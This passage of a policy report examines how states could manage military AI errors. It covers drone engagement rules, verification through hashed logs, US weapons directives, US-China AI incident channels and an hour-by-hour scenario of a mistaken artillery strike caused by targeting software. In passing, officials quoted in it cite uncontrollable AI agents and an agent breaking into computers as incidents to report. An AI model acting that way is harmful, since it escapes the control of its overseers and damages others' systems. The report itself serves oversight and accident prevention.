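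The older rules do not fully cover uncrewed aircraft. *Uncrewed but Confident*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. It argues that this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that states have a self-interested reason to follow. Soldiers, for example, have a reason to spare enemies who surrender, because enemies who can't surrender will fight to the death. For machines, Horowitz and Scharre consider a rule of firing only after being fired at. If every state followed it, no machine would start a fight.

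A drone programmed never to shoot first may still do so if it wrongly concludes that it is under attack. Suppose two countries' drones meet 1,000 times a year, with one drone from each country at each meeting, and each drone makes that mistake in one meeting out of 10,000. The chance of at least one unprovoked shot in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Both governments could still truthfully say that they had programmed their drones never to shoot first.

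Verification is difficult because inspectors can't tell from the outside how a drone's software will behave. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists verifiable compliance among the conditions that make arms control feasible. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows what a neural network will do, and methods for interpreting networks are not yet mature enough to convince experts on both sides.

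Horowitz and Scharre reply that other countries can watch what a drone does without reading its code. Watching works for a rule about keeping 500 metres away, because radar can measure the distance. It works less well for explaining a mistaken shot, because a shot looks the same on radar whether software misidentified the target or an officer ordered the attack.

A government could also exploit the agreement by ordering an attack and then using the hotline to report a malfunction. The victim can guard against this by counting such claims. If a type of drone really malfunctions once a year on average, three independent malfunctions should occur in the same month only about once in 11,000 months. However, a single bad software update could cause all three, so the victim should ask what the drones had in common before concluding that the government is lying.

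The victim can also ask for a concession that a liar would be reluctant to make. For example, the government that fired could ground every drone running the same software until engineers found the fault. This would weaken its forces even if the fault were real, but would be a greater setback if it had planned further attacks.

Each military could also send the other a digital fingerprint of its logs every hour. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the logs, and it does not reveal their contents. After an incident, the military involved would hand over its log for the relevant minutes, and the other side would recompute the code. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint arrived. It would not show that the log was accurate, because a government planning a fake accident could write a false entry in advance. The military involved would also still have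 to reveal that part of its log.

The proposal has led to further research but no agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the proposal's feasibility, as well as a workshop with military officers, officials and AI companies. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that such measures may not work in a full crisis. They may do more good beforehand, by preventing the incident that would start one.

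### The Political Declaration and American weapons rules

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its endorsers promise to test their systems, train people to recognise automation bias, use methods that their own defence staff can audit, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration's definition of military AI includes decision-support software, so it covers programs like Maven as well as weapons.

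*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed the declaration. They include the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or Iran. The declaration therefore mostly connects countries that already have other ways to explain an accident to each other. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that it is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also does not require a government to notify another country after a mistaken strike.

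American rules on weapons are stricter but narrower. The main one is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and measures to reduce unintended attacks.

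The directive generally requires senior officials to approve a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons from this review, including human-supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to handle. A system like Patriot could be exempt, but it would still need testing.

The directive applies only to weapons. If a weapon's own software finds and prioritises targets for an operator, the testing requirements cover that software. If a separate program puts a building on a target list and an officer sends a missile there, the requirements cover the missile but not the list. At Minab, the error was in the target data.

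Other American policies also apply to decision-support systems, but less strictly. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, as described by CNAS, require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability matters most after an error, because investigators need to reconstruct how a target got onto the list. But these principles are general and do not provide the senior review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress had not passed either bill when *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) described them in November.

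### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping reopened talks between their militaries and agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Lawfare. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement had no method of verification and did not cover conventional weapons or the software that analyses warnings.

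The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's term, "SI incidents", and that of China's State Council, "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Neither statement defined an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also did not give a starting date or specify what information the two sides would share.

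Most of the examples officials and experts have given are civilian. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel could also cover a mistaken strike, but there is no public evidence that it does.

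Its practical arrangements were also unclear two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules might help with a runaway commercial program, but they would not require an army to report an error in its targeting software.

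Military contacts would probably be more useful after a mistaken strike. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a two-day meeting between the US and Chinese militaries on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and talks in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about accident prevention, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

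A telephone line between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The annual naval reviews gave American and Soviet officers such a habit.

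President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the countries should keep AI under human control.

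The commitment would be weak even if it were put in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "major" in the commitment could also exclude a single missile. The strike on Minab would have complied, since people approved the target and launched the missiles.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text, given in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. There seems to be no public account of a separate session of the US–China AI dialogue that month, although both governments had scheduled one.

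### A mistaken bombardment, hour by hour

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war. The artillery fire between countries A and B is one scenario that can be used to test the proposed procedures. A's software mistook A's own supply convoy for an invasion, and at 05:06 A's guns killed 12 of B's soldiers. In this test, the two countries had already agreed on a permanent communication line between their military operations centres, a duty to preserve records and a yearly review.

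| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 05:08 | B's duty officer calls and asks whether A has ordered an attack |
| 05:10 | B's guns return fire |
| 05:11 | A's duty officer says that B's tanks have crossed the border, and gives their position |
| 05:13 | B's officer says that B has no vehicles there |
| 05:20 | A's staff reach the convoy by radio |
| 05:25 | A stops firing and tells B that the attack was a mistake |
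| 05:30 | B stops firing but keeps watching A's guns |
| 06:00 | A preserves the records and stops using the software's reports along the whole border |
| 07:00 | The defence ministers speak, and A sends the convoy's route and times |
| 09:00 | Both governments announce what happened |
| 14:00 | B's officers examine A's evidence at a border post |

At 05:08 A doesn't know that it has made a mistake, so a duty to report errors would be useless and B has to make the first call. B's denial at 05:13 proves little, since an attacker would also deny attacking, but it gives A's staff a reason to check one particular place. They might never have checked it if B had only protested to A's foreign ministry.

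At 05:25, A should say only what it knows. It can confirm that its guns have stopped firing and that its troops are staying on their side, and promise another call at 06:00. It doesn't yet know whether the classifier, a missing position report or an officer's haste caused the error. If A guesses and has to correct itself by noon, B will have a reason to doubt everything else A said.

B takes a risk by holding its fire. If A is lying, the pause gives A time to prepare another attack. B can reduce the danger without harming A by moving its guns and sending soldiers to shelter. It can also use its own radar and drones to check that A's guns are silent and no troops are advancing.

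Suspending the software at 06:00 limits further mistakes, because every post on the border may be running the same version. It also leaves A with less warning of a real attack, so A may hesitate to tell B about the suspension. A could send extra patrols to the border before announcing it.

By the afternoon B wants to see why A fired. A can show B's officers the drone picture at the border post without giving them the file, and can blur the picture to hide how good the camera is. It should show lorries and recovery vehicles on the road A described, at times that match B's radar recordings. A may refuse to reveal the classifier's threshold or code. B could accept that, because it mainly needs to know whether A really believed it was under attack. The order to fire, with its time and stated reason, is better evidence of that than the code.

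The two armies would still need to discuss the incident at their yearly review. B could ask whether A had retrained the classifier and now required a radio check before firing. It could also ask A to demonstrate the classifier on pictures of the same convoy. A could ask why B's guns returned fire two minutes after B's officer had called to ask what was happening.
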